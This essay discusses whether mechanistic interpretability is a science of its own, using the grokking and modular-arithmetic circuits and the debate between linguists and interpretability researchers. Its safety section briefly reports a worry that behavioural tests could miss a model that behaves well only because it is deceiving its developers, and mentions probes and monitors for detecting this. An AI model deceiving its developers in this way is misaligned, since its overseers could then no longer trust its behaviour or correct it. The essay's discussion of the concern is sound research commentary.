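In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons to add modulo 113. Its input was two numbers and an equals sign. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes before 6. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the others. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

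The algorithm is easier to follow with P = 7. Take a = 3 and b = 6. The sum is 9, so the right answer is 2.

1. The network places each number on a circle. The angle for a number is the number times w = 2πk/P, where k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1, each step is a seventh of a turn, so 3 is at 154° and 6 is at 309°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine, which are (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (0.62, −0.78) for 6.
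2. It adds the angles by multiplying these values:

   cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22

   sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb) = (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97

   These are the cosine and sine of 103°, the angle for 2. The sum went once around the circle, which took care of the 7.
3. For every possible answer c, it computes

   cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc).

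This equals 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. It is smaller for any other c.
4. It repeats this for several frequencies, adds up the cosines and favours the c with the highest total.

| Possible answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **3.00** |
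| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

With k = 1 alone, the answers 1 and 3 score fairly close to the right one. The problem is worse when P is larger. When P is 113, the best wrong answer at any single frequency scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. Adding frequencies helps because different wrong answers score high at each one. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five had the same weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6.

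They have several kinds of evidence that the network really does this. They found the five frequencies in the numbers it learned for its tokens, and again in the activations of its heads and neurons. The formula with the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's scores for possible answers. When they replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the error on the test pairs fell. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

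Knowing the algorithm also let them explain the sudden jump in accuracy. They tracked how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them, and both measures changed gradually before the jump. The network had been building the circular algorithm alongside its memorised answers. Accuracy on new pairs then jumped while weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights, removed the memorised answers.

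The explanation uses no linguistic concepts. Describing the inputs as sentences of a tiny formal language, each made of two numbers and an equals sign, doesn't help to explain how this network finds the answers, because the description would be equally true of a network that had memorised them all. The inputs don't need to be text either. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports periodic features and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that received the numbers as pictures.

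But this example is close to a best case, because the network is tiny, the task has an exact definition, and researchers can test every possible input. Even here, the result doesn't generalise completely. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), changing the training settings leads to different circuits for the same task. Simple one-layer networks without attention use every available frequency, as in the table above, while one-layer transformers use far fewer.

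Multiplication modulo a prime caused a different problem. Networks learn it too, but researchers looking for frequencies found all of them at once, so the network seemed to be using a messier algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock*, a paper from the 2026 ICML workshop on mechanistic interpretability, attributes this to the analysis. It uses an old trick of writing each number as a power of some fixed number, so that multiplying numbers becomes adding exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 3² is 2 and 3³ is 6. To multiply 2 by 6, adding the exponents gives 5, and 3⁵ is 5 modulo 7, the same as the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. The network can therefore multiply by adding on a circle, provided that it arranges the numbers by exponent. In that order, a few frequencies are enough to describe the network.

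### Images, chess and safety

Researchers looked inside image models well before they studied how models do arithmetic. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, includes in its history work by Zeiler and Fergus on AlexNet, an early deep image classifier. They found that its first layers detected edges and deeper layers responded to increasingly complex patterns. Olah's group later looked for circuits, one of which might, for instance, detect cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector and checking that the wheels are underneath. This explanation concerns shapes and their positions, so a theory of grammar would not improve it.

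Safety is the other main argument for independence. Developers decide how a model learns but not what it learns, and Barez and colleagues worry that behavioural tests could miss a model that behaves well only because it is deceiving its developers. They discuss several uses for knowledge of a model's internals, including removing dangerous knowledge, steering the model away from bad behaviour, and monitoring its activations for warning signs. Someone with these aims need not care how the model handles grammar, such as the choice between "are" and "is".

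But motivation alone is weak evidence of a separate science, and it's still unclear how much the field has improved safety. Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer, and say it isn't clear that current methods can handle the most worrying failures. The products people use also include more than a model. An AI agent may call other programs, search the web or work with copies of itself, so a complete explanation of how the network picks its next token might not explain what the whole system does.

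In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give a modest example of a finding with some relevance to safety. To learn which answers Gemma, a Google language model, rates as good, they had it write several answers to each of many ordinary requests and score them. They then added a new word to its vocabulary and trained it so that asking for a "good" answer in the new sense would favour the answers Gemma had scored highly. The training changed only the numbers that represent the new word.

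When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma gave one in effusive language. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Refusals were often among the answers that Gemma scored lowest. This could matter because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and also use models to grade answers. But a refusal to give a tiramisu recipe deserves a low score, so we can't infer from this experiment how Gemma would grade a refusal to explain how to make a bomb.

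### Do we have the words?

Hewitt and colleagues did the experiment to support a broader argument that researchers should coin words for machine concepts and teach machines words for human ones. They assume that a given machine lacks some human concepts, that people lack some of the machine's concepts, and that even concepts that seem to match probably differ in detail. Calling a neuron that responds to positive reviews a "sentiment neuron" encourages people to assume that the machine's category is the same as ours, while a new word would remind them to check.

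If they are right, this is a problem for anyone who expects linguistics to provide the vocabulary of interpretability, because "subject" and "plural" are existing human words too. Linguistic structure is one of their examples of a human-like concept that researchers look for in models.

Hewitt and colleagues' best evidence for concepts that humans lack comes from games. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016 surprised top players, and Hewitt's group thinks the general idea behind it is still unknown. In 2023, Schut and colleagues studied the chess program AlphaZero, extracted concepts that human players didn't have, and taught them to four top grandmasters.

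One objection is that we can always describe a new concept by combining old words. Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept this but reply that long descriptions are too clumsy to think with, just as it would be hard to talk about houses without the word "house". They also expect machine concepts to become less like ours as models improve, because a machine that can do things we can't will presumably have concepts we lack.

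The experiments support the argument less well than the chess evidence does. In two of the three, the new word conveyed a human concept to the machine. One made Gemma follow instructions about length, and the other made its answers more varied. Without the new word, Gemma guessed 5 and 7 so often that after 100 attempts at guessing a number between 1 and 9, it had only about a 20% chance of having found the right one. The new word raised this chance a lot. These results show that a new word can be a good way to control a model, but not that our existing words are inadequate to describe it. Only the third experiment, on good answers, conveyed a machine concept to humans, and Hewitt and colleagues described what they found in ordinary English.

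Modular arithmetic also complicates the argument. Linguistic vocabulary would not have helped researchers, but they didn't need to invent new words. They needed the right branch of existing mathematics, and the multiplication network looked incomprehensible when they chose the wrong one. Daniel Tan's 2024 post *mech interp lacks good paradigms* includes a joke about the same kind of mistake. Someone studies what is evidently entropy without knowing the concept, notices that it rises with temperature and when two gases mix, and decides that it "must be polysemantic", the field's term for a neuron with several unrelated meanings.

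The work of Hewitt and colleagues is also hard to use in support of a separate science of reverse engineering, because they reject complete reverse engineering as a goal. They doubt that a full map of a large model's circuits is feasible. They also doubt that such a map would produce understanding, because biologists have the complete wiring diagram of a small worm and still can't explain how the worm works. They place their new words halfway between mechanistic detail and tests of behaviour.

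### A natural science of formal objects

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask what kind of science mechanistic interpretability is. Natural sciences such as physics and biology explain physical phenomena through observation and experiment. Formal sciences study abstract systems by proving results from axioms, and the paper's examples are algebra, decision theory, music theory and formal linguistics.

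Interpretability has features of both a formal and a natural science. A neural network is a mathematical function whose weights are all known, so researchers can measure anything inside it exactly and repeat any experiment perfectly. But they usually study it as a biologist would, by forming and testing hypotheses rather than proving theorems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that interpretability is a natural science whose objects are artificial and formal, and they call it the "strange science".

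This standard for natural science separates interpretability from formal linguistics, but not from linguistics as a whole. Psycholinguists who measure reading times also meet it, as do computational linguists who intervene on a model's activations.

They also define mechanistic interpretability by four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself, not the larger product built around it. It must refer to things that are really in the network, not to convenient fictions. It must trace causes step by step without gaps, and it must be falsifiable. They contrast such causal explanations with ones that appeal to general laws, such as a linguist's explanation of the structure of human languages by the laws of universal grammar.

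That difference between two kinds of explanation is probably the clearest one in the case for independence. But the definition doesn't restrict the subject matter. A complete account of how a model makes the verb agree in number with "keys" would satisfy all four conditions and still be about grammar.

Any such science also depends on people being able to understand what they find. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that they can, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence, within some class of explanatory complexity. The weak version is that they can understand most of it. Both versions fail if a model relies heavily on concepts that no human could ever grasp, and in that case Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers should consider working on something else.

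They offer no arguments for the conjecture and ask others to make it precise and prove it. Nobody has defined the classes in the phrase "some class of explanatory complexity", so whenever researchers failed to understand a model, a defender could keep the principle by putting that model in a higher class. The grandmasters' success with AlphaZero's concepts is encouraging, but Schut and colleagues deliberately looked for teachable concepts.

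### The argument about paradigms

Interpretability researchers often describe their field as "pre-paradigmatic". The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who used "paradigm" to mean roughly the concepts, methods and standards that a field's researchers share. In Kuhn's account, researchers first collect facts without agreeing on which ones matter. After they adopt a paradigm, they use it to solve puzzles until failures accumulate, the field enters a crisis and a new paradigm replaces the old one.

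Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that the field has always had a paradigm, which it inherited from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the older tradition of modelling the mind with neural networks. He identifies two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain structure that people can interpret, but they had trouble explaining polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features. In the second, from 2022, researchers explained these neurons by proposing that networks store more features than they have neurons, and tried to separate the features. Sharkey thinks this wave is now in crisis too.

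He hopes the next idea might be to break up a network's weights instead of its activations, though he says this work is still early. Adam Shai, another researcher, replied that the argument would read much the same with "activation" in place of "parameter".

Sharkey's position gives little support to the case for an independent science, because he thinks interpretability has a paradigm only by belonging to an older field. He also concedes that whether it has one depends on what it is compared to, and that "pre-paradigmatic" may well be right if interpretability is part of machine learning. But he adds that interpretability has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of interesting ideas.

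A harsher reply came from a LessWrong reader, who asked in the comments on *mech interp is not pre paradigmatic* whether mechanistic interpretability is really a different field. Sharkey's history leaves out most research on explainable AI, which has a large literature on the same issues, and the reader complained that mechanistic methods keep failing in the same ways as the methods they were supposed to improve on. Computational linguists made a similar complaint, but if this reader is right, mechanistic interpretability is a branch of explainable AI and need not be a branch of linguistics.

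Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), deep-learning theorists who work outside mechanistic interpretability, judge in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the field "remains largely a qualitative science". They mean that it depends more on human judgement than on mathematical laws. They find this natural because the functions that interest people are hard to express in mathematics. It is hard, for example, to write a formula that tells dogs from cats. They would like interpretability to be the biology of deep learning, and their own work on how networks learn to be its physics.

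They have a stake in that division, since it leaves the fundamental laws to them. The judgement still seems fair of the field as a whole, although the work on modular addition is an exception because it gives a formula and measures how well it fits. A qualitative field can still be a science, and a separate one, since much of biology was qualitative for a long time.

### What researchers want from it now

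Simon and colleagues also report that the field has recently split into an ambitious camp, which still wants a full scientific explanation of how networks work, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants interventions that help in particular cases. Barez and colleagues describe pragmatic work as safety research organised around proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the problems people worry about. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has turned to the pragmatic approach.

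Hewitt and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, asked a question in early 2025 that helps explain this. If researchers had already found a model's concept of safety, wouldn't the teams that train models to be safe be using it? They had the impression that those teams relied on collecting better training data instead.

The two camps need different things from an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that a rough account may satisfy someone who wants to monitor a model, while guaranteeing its behaviour requires a very precise one. A pragmatic researcher with a probe that reliably caught deception might not care how the deception worked. The pragmatic turn is therefore a problem for the argument that the field is independent, which relied on reverse engineering as the field's distinctive aim. If usefulness is the standard, mechanistic interpretability is closer to a branch of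 safety engineering whose researchers borrow any method that works.

The ambitious camp still exists, and the field has other branches. Barez and colleagues count six orientations, including the study of how circuits develop during training, attempts to get models to explain themselves, and the use of AI to automate the research. They also include much older work in the field's history, such as Jeffrey Elman's 1991 analysis of the internal states of a small network as it read sentences word by word. On their account, several scattered communities came together under the name "mechanistic interpretability", which suggests that the field grew out of many others and doesn't obviously belong to any one of them.

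### Discipline or application?

To be a discipline of its own, interpretability would need general results about neural networks that hold whatever the networks have learned. A distinct subject matter isn't enough. Statisticians work on problems from medicine, farming and physics, and statistics is a separate discipline because its main results hold whatever the data are about.

There are candidates. Simon and colleagues list four assumptions that guide the field:

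- features correspond to directions in a network's activations
- each feature or circuit has a limited location
- only a few features or circuits matter for any given input
- complex computations consist of simpler ones

None of these assumptions is specific to language, images or numbers, but nobody can yet say exactly when they hold. If researchers could correctly predict from a network's design and training data which kind of circuit it will learn, for language models and image models alike, that would be strong evidence for a separate discipline. At the moment, changing the training settings can alter the circuit even for modular addition. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that different networks learn similar representations, and more so as they get larger, but add that the apparent similarity depends a lot on how one measures it.

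Whether interpretability is a separate science also depends on how much researchers need to know about the task. The network's way of multiplying made sense only to someone who knew enough number theory to arrange the numbers by exponent. If explaining a network always requires the theory of what it has learned, then explaining how a model handles sentences will require linguistics, and interpretability will look more like a set of methods for specialists in each subject.

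To test whether interpretability methods depend on prior knowledge of the task, one could give two teams the same trained network and tell only one of them what the task is and what experts know about it. If the other team still recovered the algorithm, and could do so for many kinds of networks, that would be good evidence that the methods work without such knowledge. Nanda and colleagues chose the task themselves, so they already knew what it was.

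## Interpretability as a partner of linguistics

If explaining a network requires a theory of what it has learned, then explaining a language model requires linguistics. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), linguists who work with language models, defend a similar position in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*. They think that models don't replace linguistic theory, that researchers need its concepts to explain what models do with language, and that linguists can learn from the explanations.

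Their article appeared in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with 25 commentaries. They describe their position as a middle one between two groups. By their account, one group finds language models as irrelevant to linguistics as submarines are to the study of fish. The other group, often engineers, thinks linguistic theory has turned out to be useless because nobody needed it to build the models.

Some commentators doubted that this position was a middle ground. The article opens with Norm, a grammarian, meeting Claudette, an engineer, for lunch, and Rawski and Heinz complained that by the end "Norm is on the menu". Futrell and Mahowald replied in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) that they have no interest in eating Norm and that linguistics "shouldn't become LLMology".

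So they reject the stronger thesis that interpreting language models simply is linguistics. Millière expects more from interpretability than they do, but he doesn't defend that thesis either. Capone and Lenci, in their commentary, worry that linguistic theory could shrink to the reverse engineering of machines.

### What each side would gain

The case that interpretability needs linguistics is mostly practical. Futrell and Mahowald write that anyone who wants to understand how language works, in a brain or in a model, has to use the constructs of linguistic theory or reinvent them. In their own experiments, they needed linguists' existing descriptions of phenomena to know which sentences to compare. One such phenomenon is the filler–gap dependency, as in "What did Anna buy?", where "what" is understood as the object of "buy" even though it is at the other end of the sentence.

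The words "or else reinvent them" make the claim hard to refute, though, because any useful concept an outsider found that linguists already had would count as a reinvention. It would count against the claim if someone found a property inside models that predicted verb forms as well as "subject" does and that no grammar had mentioned. So far the evidence on agreement supports Futrell and Mahowald. Solinsky and Pakhomov's sparse autoencoder learned its entries without grammatical labels, but the researchers needed the concept of a plural noun to recognise what some of them were.

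Linguists would mainly gain new ideas about learning. The generative tradition, which began with Chomsky, holds that children can learn a language from limited evidence because an innate universal grammar restricts the grammars they can consider, and that this restriction also explains why languages resemble one another. This view had seemed almost inevitable, because a learner flexible enough to memorise its data was expected to do so and fail on anything new.

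Large neural networks don't behave that way. They are flexible enough to memorise their training data, yet they often generalise better than more restricted models. Futrell and Mahowald attribute this to a soft bias, meaning that training can reach very complicated solutions but tends to reach simpler ones. Elsewhere in the article, they cite an experiment by Ahuja and colleagues (2025) as evidence that models can learn the structure behind agreement without seeing a subject separated from its verb. Ahuja and colleagues trained models on English-like text in which the subject and verb were always adjacent. The text could include "I saw the key to the cabinets" but never "The key to the cabinets is on the table". The models still preferred "is" in the second sentence, even though a rule based on the nearest noun fitted the training text equally well.

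Universal grammar could still be the right account of how children learn language, since they learn from far fewer words than models do. But its defenders can no longer argue that learning would be impossible without hard restrictions. An experiment like this one also doesn't show what the models learned internally, which is a question for interpretability research.

### Real patterns

Researchers might find that a model handles agreement perfectly through a tangle of components, none of which corresponds neatly to "subject" or "number". Futrell and Mahowald argue that this would not show that there is no such thing as a subject, and they borrow their reason from the philosopher Daniel Dennett.

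Dennett's idea is easiest to see in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. One arrangement of five live cells, called a glider, reappears every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Someone who has noticed this can predict that after 400 steps the glider will be 100 cells further on, unless it hits something, without updating the grid 400 times as someone who knows only the rules would have to.

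On Dennett's view the glider is a real pattern. He counts a description as real if it makes prediction and causal reasoning much easier than the lower-level description does, even if the lower level could in principle predict everything without it. For Dennett, beliefs and desires are real in the same way. He imagines aliens who predict human behaviour perfectly from the physics of atoms. They know that a clump of atoms will move towards the coffee shop, but not that a person wants coffee and believes the shop sells it. Their theory is accurate but very cumbersome, and it doesn't generalise to the next customer.

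Futrell and Mahowald think that a theory of agreement that described circuits but had no concept of a subject would be like the aliens' theory. If 1,000 nouns can fill each slot in "The ___ to the ___", there are a million combinations, and the rule that the verb agrees with the head of the subject gives the right verb form for all of them. They connect this to compression, using an example from Stephen Wolfram. The decimal expansion of 3227/555 is 5.8144144144..., with 144 repeating, so we can tell that the millionth digit after the point is 4 without calculating the digits before it. There is no such shortcut for the digits of pi. They argue that language must be more like the fraction, because otherwise neither linguists nor language models could have found anything in it to learn.

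In *The language of real patterns*, Nefdt and Ladyman object that Futrell and Mahowald's analogy with the Game of Life is backwards. In the Game of Life, complicated patterns such as gliders emerge from simple, discrete rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald have a tidy grammar emerging from a messy network. If the analogy held, formal grammar would correspond to the underlying rules and statistical patterns to the gliders. Nefdt and Ladyman also ask whether the patterns are in the sentences people produce or in people's minds, which are what followers of Chomsky care about.

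Futrell and Mahowald reply that belief is the better analogy because it is a tidy concept applied to a messy brain, which is the relationship they want the analogy to capture. People also believe things they have never thought about, such as that the moon isn't made of cheese, and probably nothing in the head consistently corresponds to such a belief.

That answers the first objection, because Dennett's test concerns how much a description helps, not whether the level below it is simple. The question about location is harder. Futrell and Mahowald treat grammar as an account of linguistic behaviour that holds for both brains and models, whatever their underlying mechanisms. If so, a failure to find subjects inside a model could never count against the concept of a subject. If two rival grammars predicted the same sentences equally economically, both would be real patterns, and looking inside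 a model would help linguists choose between them only if the choice was partly about mechanisms.

### C-command inside a model

Futrell and Mahowald do think mechanisms matter, and they use a thought experiment about c-command to explain what linguists could learn from one. C-command is a relation between positions in the tree that represents a sentence's structure. Here is a simplified tree, in which S is the sentence, NP a noun phrase and VP a verb phrase:

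```
               S
           /       \
        NP           VP
       /  \         /  \
  Anna's brother blamed himself
```

Two nodes with the same parent are sisters. A node c-commands its sister and everything below its sister. The sister of the noun phrase "Anna's brother" is the verb phrase, so the noun phrase c-commands "himself". The sister of "Anna's" is "brother", so "Anna's" c-commands only that word.

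This helps to explain why "Anna's brother blamed herself" is ungrammatical. Roughly, a word like "himself" or "herself" has to refer back to a phrase in its clause that c-commands it. "Anna" comes before "herself" and matches it in gender, but is too deep inside the subject to c-command it. In "Anna blamed herself", "Anna" is the whole subject and c-commands "herself", so the sentence is grammatical.

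Suppose an interpretability method gives a representation of every pair of words in a sentence, and one neuron is positive if and only if the first word c-commands the second. It would be positive for "Anna" and "herself" in the short sentence and negative for "Anna's" and "himself" in the longer one. Futrell and Mahowald say that no experiment would ever give such a clean result, but they would draw four conclusions if one did. First, c-command would be useful for processing English, because the model had learned it without being explicitly trained to. Second, it would be learnable without much built-in knowledge of language, which should make people less confident that universal grammar is needed. Third, linguists could compare rival theories by checking which relations the model represents most prominently. Fourth, and most important to them, linguists would have a working example of how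 a network of simple units, like a brain, can represent an abstract relation in a tree.

The first conclusion is slightly premature, because a neuron that tracks c-command perfectly might not affect the model's predictions. Similarly, a successful probe might read information that the model never uses. To check, a researcher could give the model "Anna's brother blamed", make the neuron's activation positive for "Anna's" and "blamed", and see whether "herself" becomes more probable. Causal methods of this kind, which Futrell and Mahowald favour elsewhere, could easily provide the missing evidence.

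If nobody found the neuron, we could conclude much less. The researchers might have used the wrong method, models might manage without c-command although people need it, or people might not need it either. Futrell and Mahowald say that even this result could suggest new hypotheses. But a defender of c-command could attribute the failure to the method or to a difference between models and people, so the experiment is better at supporting a theory than at refuting it.

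### Millière's algorithms

In his commentary, *Keeping it real*, Millière agrees with most of this but says "real pattern" is too weak a notion, because many stable statistical regularities qualify. In his view, linguistic theories are usually more specific because they are hypotheses about algorithms, meaning which structures a system builds and how it transforms them. He thinks researchers can use interpretability to find out which algorithms a model uses.

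He proposes to do this with causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm faithfully describes a network. Researchers write the algorithm as a small set of variables, pair each variable with part of the model's activations, and change both in matching ways. The pairing is good if the model's output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Two hypothetical algorithms illustrate what interpretability adds to testing a model's behaviour. Algorithm A has one variable, the grammatical number of the subject, and makes the verb match it. Algorithm B has one variable for the number of the nearest noun and another for whether the subject and that noun differ in number. It makes the verb match the nearest noun, then reverses the choice if the two nouns differ. Both algorithms always choose the right verb after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet", so testing a model on such phrases cannot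 reveal which one it uses.

Interventions can help identify which variable a part of a model's activations carries. For example, when a model reads "The keys to the cabinet" and predicts "are", researchers can replace one part of its activations with the same part from its run on another phrase. The table gives the verb the model should then predict for each variable that this part might carry.

| Phrase that supplies the activations | A: number of the subject | B: number of the nearest noun | B: whether the nouns differ |
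|---|---|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet" | is | are | is |
| "The key to the cabinets" | is | is | are |
| "The keys to the cabinets" | are | is | is |

Each variable produces a different pattern of answers. If the model answers "is", "is", "are" across hundreds of such sets, researchers have good evidence that this part of the model carries the subject's grammatical number.

A known worry about this method is that if researchers may use any mapping between network and algorithm, however convoluted, they can make almost any network seem to implement almost any algorithm. Millière suggests allowing only fairly simple mappings, and requiring the algorithm to predict the model's behaviour under new interventions and on sentences unlike those in its training data.

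Futrell and Mahowald share his enthusiasm for the method but are "perhaps more skeptical" about how clean the answers will be. They don't expect to find a classical linguistic algorithm in neat form in a system that spreads its information over many components, or in the brain, and they suggest that linguists may have to get used to "shades of gray". As an example of a graded category, they cite Papadimitriou and colleagues (2021), who found that BERT represented subjects but treated the subject of "The dog chased the cat" as more of a subject than that of "The dog slept".

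Much of this disagreement is about what each side expects to find, and both could describe many results in their own terms. If algorithm A correctly predicted the results of 90% of the interventions, Millière could say that the model implements A with some noise, and Futrell and Mahowald could say that the model is roughly A-like. They would disagree more if a second algorithm, B, also predicted 90%. Millière would then want better experiments to identify the right one, while Futrell and Mahowald would be readier to accept that neither was exactly right. Millière asks for "high" accuracy without saying how high, so agreeing on a threshold in advance would make the dispute easier to settle.

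His claim that grammars are hypotheses about algorithms is also open to question. In another of the commentaries, R. Thomas McCoy suggests placing a generative theory at Marr's computational level, which describes what is computed but not the steps. If that is right, algorithms A and B could both satisfy the same grammar of agreement. Finding A in a model would then support a particular psycholinguistic theory of processing, but would be weaker evidence about the grammar itself.

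### Generative or distributional?

If models do contain linguistic structure, a further question is which linguistic theories they support. Futrell and Mahowald lean towards usage-based theories, in which grammar emerges from the statistics of how people use language, and towards distributional semantics, which starts from the idea that words that appear in similar contexts tend to have related meanings. J. R. Firth put this idea as "You shall know a word by the company it keeps", and Millière traces it to Zellig Harris in 1954.

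Older distributional models such as word2vec had trouble representing sentences. One method was to average the vectors of a sentence's words, but this gives the same result for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". Language models also learn from the distribution of words, but they can distinguish these sentences. Futrell and Mahowald count them as a success for the distributional approach because they overcame what many had considered its basic limitation. They write that a connectionist of the 1980s could look at language models and say "I knew it could work", and a generative linguist would find that harder to say.

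McCoy replies that models can implement generative theories as well. His example is Optimality Theory, a generative theory in which a grammar is a ranking of constraints. A language can violate a constraint when a higher-ranked one requires it. For syllables, the constraints include "begin with a consonant", "don't end with a consonant" and "don't add or drop sounds". If the last one ranks highest, the syllable "at" stays as it is. If it ranks lower, speakers would add a consonant at the start or drop the "t". No ranking of these constraints would make every syllable end in a consonant, so such a language is impossible under the theory.

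McCoy and colleagues first trained a network on many artificial languages that the theory allows, so that it would learn what such languages have in common. The network could then learn a new language's syllable patterns from 100 examples, while standard networks needed 20,000. It also handled words longer than any it was trained on. It could even learn languages that the theory rules out as impossible, but only with much more data, so the difference between possible and impossible languages was a matter of degree for the network.

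The experiment shows that researchers can train generative biases into a network. McCoy leaves open whether ordinary language models have such biases, but suggests that they might acquire some from their architecture or from the highly structured computer code in their training data. Futrell and Mahowald agree that this is possible and say it would be a "striking victory for generativism" if a learner with few built-in assumptions arrived at the representations that generative linguists had proposed. They rightly see no contradiction with their own view, since a generative grammar could be part of what a model learns through distributional learning.

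Capone and Lenci call language models the most advanced product of distributional semantics, a description that Futrell and Mahowald quote approvingly. But Capone and Lenci doubt that taking the models apart will produce a theory of language. In their view, a language is a system that maps forms to meanings, and models learn only forms, along with whatever meaning they can recover from the way forms occur together. Engineers could learn aerodynamics from aeroplanes because aeroplanes really fly, but on this view language models don't really map between form and meaning.

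They still want linguists to use models, but as a test of independently developed theories, much as theoretical physicists use experiments. They add that nobody can look for a linguistic category inside a model without first defining it, and that the definition has to come from linguistics, so linguists decide what to look for in this partnership.

### How theory can narrow the search

The sound patterns of Turkish show how much a linguistic theory can help here. The plural ending is *-ler* or *-lar*, depending on the last vowel of the noun, as in *evler* (houses) and *atlar* (horses). Turkish has eight vowels, so researchers who knew only that the last vowel decides the ending would have to consider 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, one for each way of assigning the two endings to the vowels.

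Phonologists describe the same eight vowels with three features: whether the tongue is towards the front or back of the mouth, whether it is high or low, and whether the lips are rounded. They expect a rule like this to depend on a feature rather than an arbitrary list of vowels. If it depends on a single feature, only six rules are left, two for each feature, because either value of the feature could take *-ler*. In the correct rule, front vowels (*e, i, ö, ü*) take *-ler* and back vowels (*a, ı, o, u*) take *-lar*. Linguists call this pattern vowel harmony.

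A shorter list of hypotheses makes a false discovery less likely. If each wrong rule has a 1% chance of fitting a model's activations by luck, researchers should expect two or three of 255 wrong rules to fit, but only 0.05 on average if they test five. Futrell and Mahowald warn that an interpretability method can be flexible enough to find structure that isn't there, and limiting the hypotheses in advance is one protection against this.

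The theory also suggests which interventions to try. The Turkish ending for "in" or "at" has four forms. Its vowel follows vowel harmony, and its consonant assimilates to the preceding sound, becoming *d* after voiced sounds (made with the vocal cords vibrating) and *t* after voiceless ones.

| Last vowel of the noun | After a voiced sound | After a voiceless sound |
|---|---|---|
| Front | *evde* (in the house) | *sepette* (in the basket) |
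| Back | *okulda* (at school) | *kitapta* (in the book) |

On the phonologists' account, these are two separate choices. A language model could instead have learned four whole endings and when to use each. To test this, researchers could run a model on *ev*, for which it should predict *-de*, and copy in activations from a run on *kitap*. If the model makes the two choices separately, copying only the part that carries the vowel feature should produce *evda*, and copying only the part that carries voicing should produce *evte*. Neither is correct Turkish, so the model is unlikely to have memorised them. A model that learned four whole endings should produce only *-de* or *-ta*.

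Testing only the six rules narrows the search, but the model may do something that isn't on the list. It learns from spelling, not sound, and it has to handle exceptions such as *saatler* (hours), which has a back vowel but takes *-ler*. Researchers who reported only the best rule could miss that the model was doing something else. They would notice if they also reported how often that rule was right, since a low score would suggest that the theory had left out what the model was doing.

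### Is there an explanation that people could grasp?

All of this assumes that some explanation of a model's language is simple enough for people to understand, which some AI researchers doubt. Futrell and Mahowald quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, on a network that recognises pedestrians. He said that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem ages ago. They also quote Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), who write that it may be intractable to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. On this view, complex behaviour of any kind, not only in AI, may have no explanation that a person could understand.

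Futrell and Mahowald answer that linguists already have compact theories of how people judge new sentences and how much languages vary, and that these theories have helped to explain models as well as people. They add that the pessimism has helped to distance many AI developers from linguistics and cognitive science.

The reply counters the general version of the pessimism. Hinton's argument shows that no simple set of rules can do everything needed to recognise pedestrians, but a rule can explain part of a behaviour without being able to produce all of it. The rule for agreement, for example, correctly predicts a great many verbs, though nobody could build a language model from it. Any short description of a terabyte of numbers also loses detail, but a scientific theory doesn't need to preserve all of it.

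A pessimist could still say that grammar is the easy part. Formal semantics, the mathematical study of meaning, can explain why "Every lion sleeps" and "Leo is a lion" together imply "Leo sleeps", and the explanation works whatever "lion" means. Goodale and Mascarenhas, two of the commentators, consider it a virtue of the field that it treats the meanings of such words as placeholders. But a language model also has to represent what lions are, and this kind of information may take up most of its terabyte.

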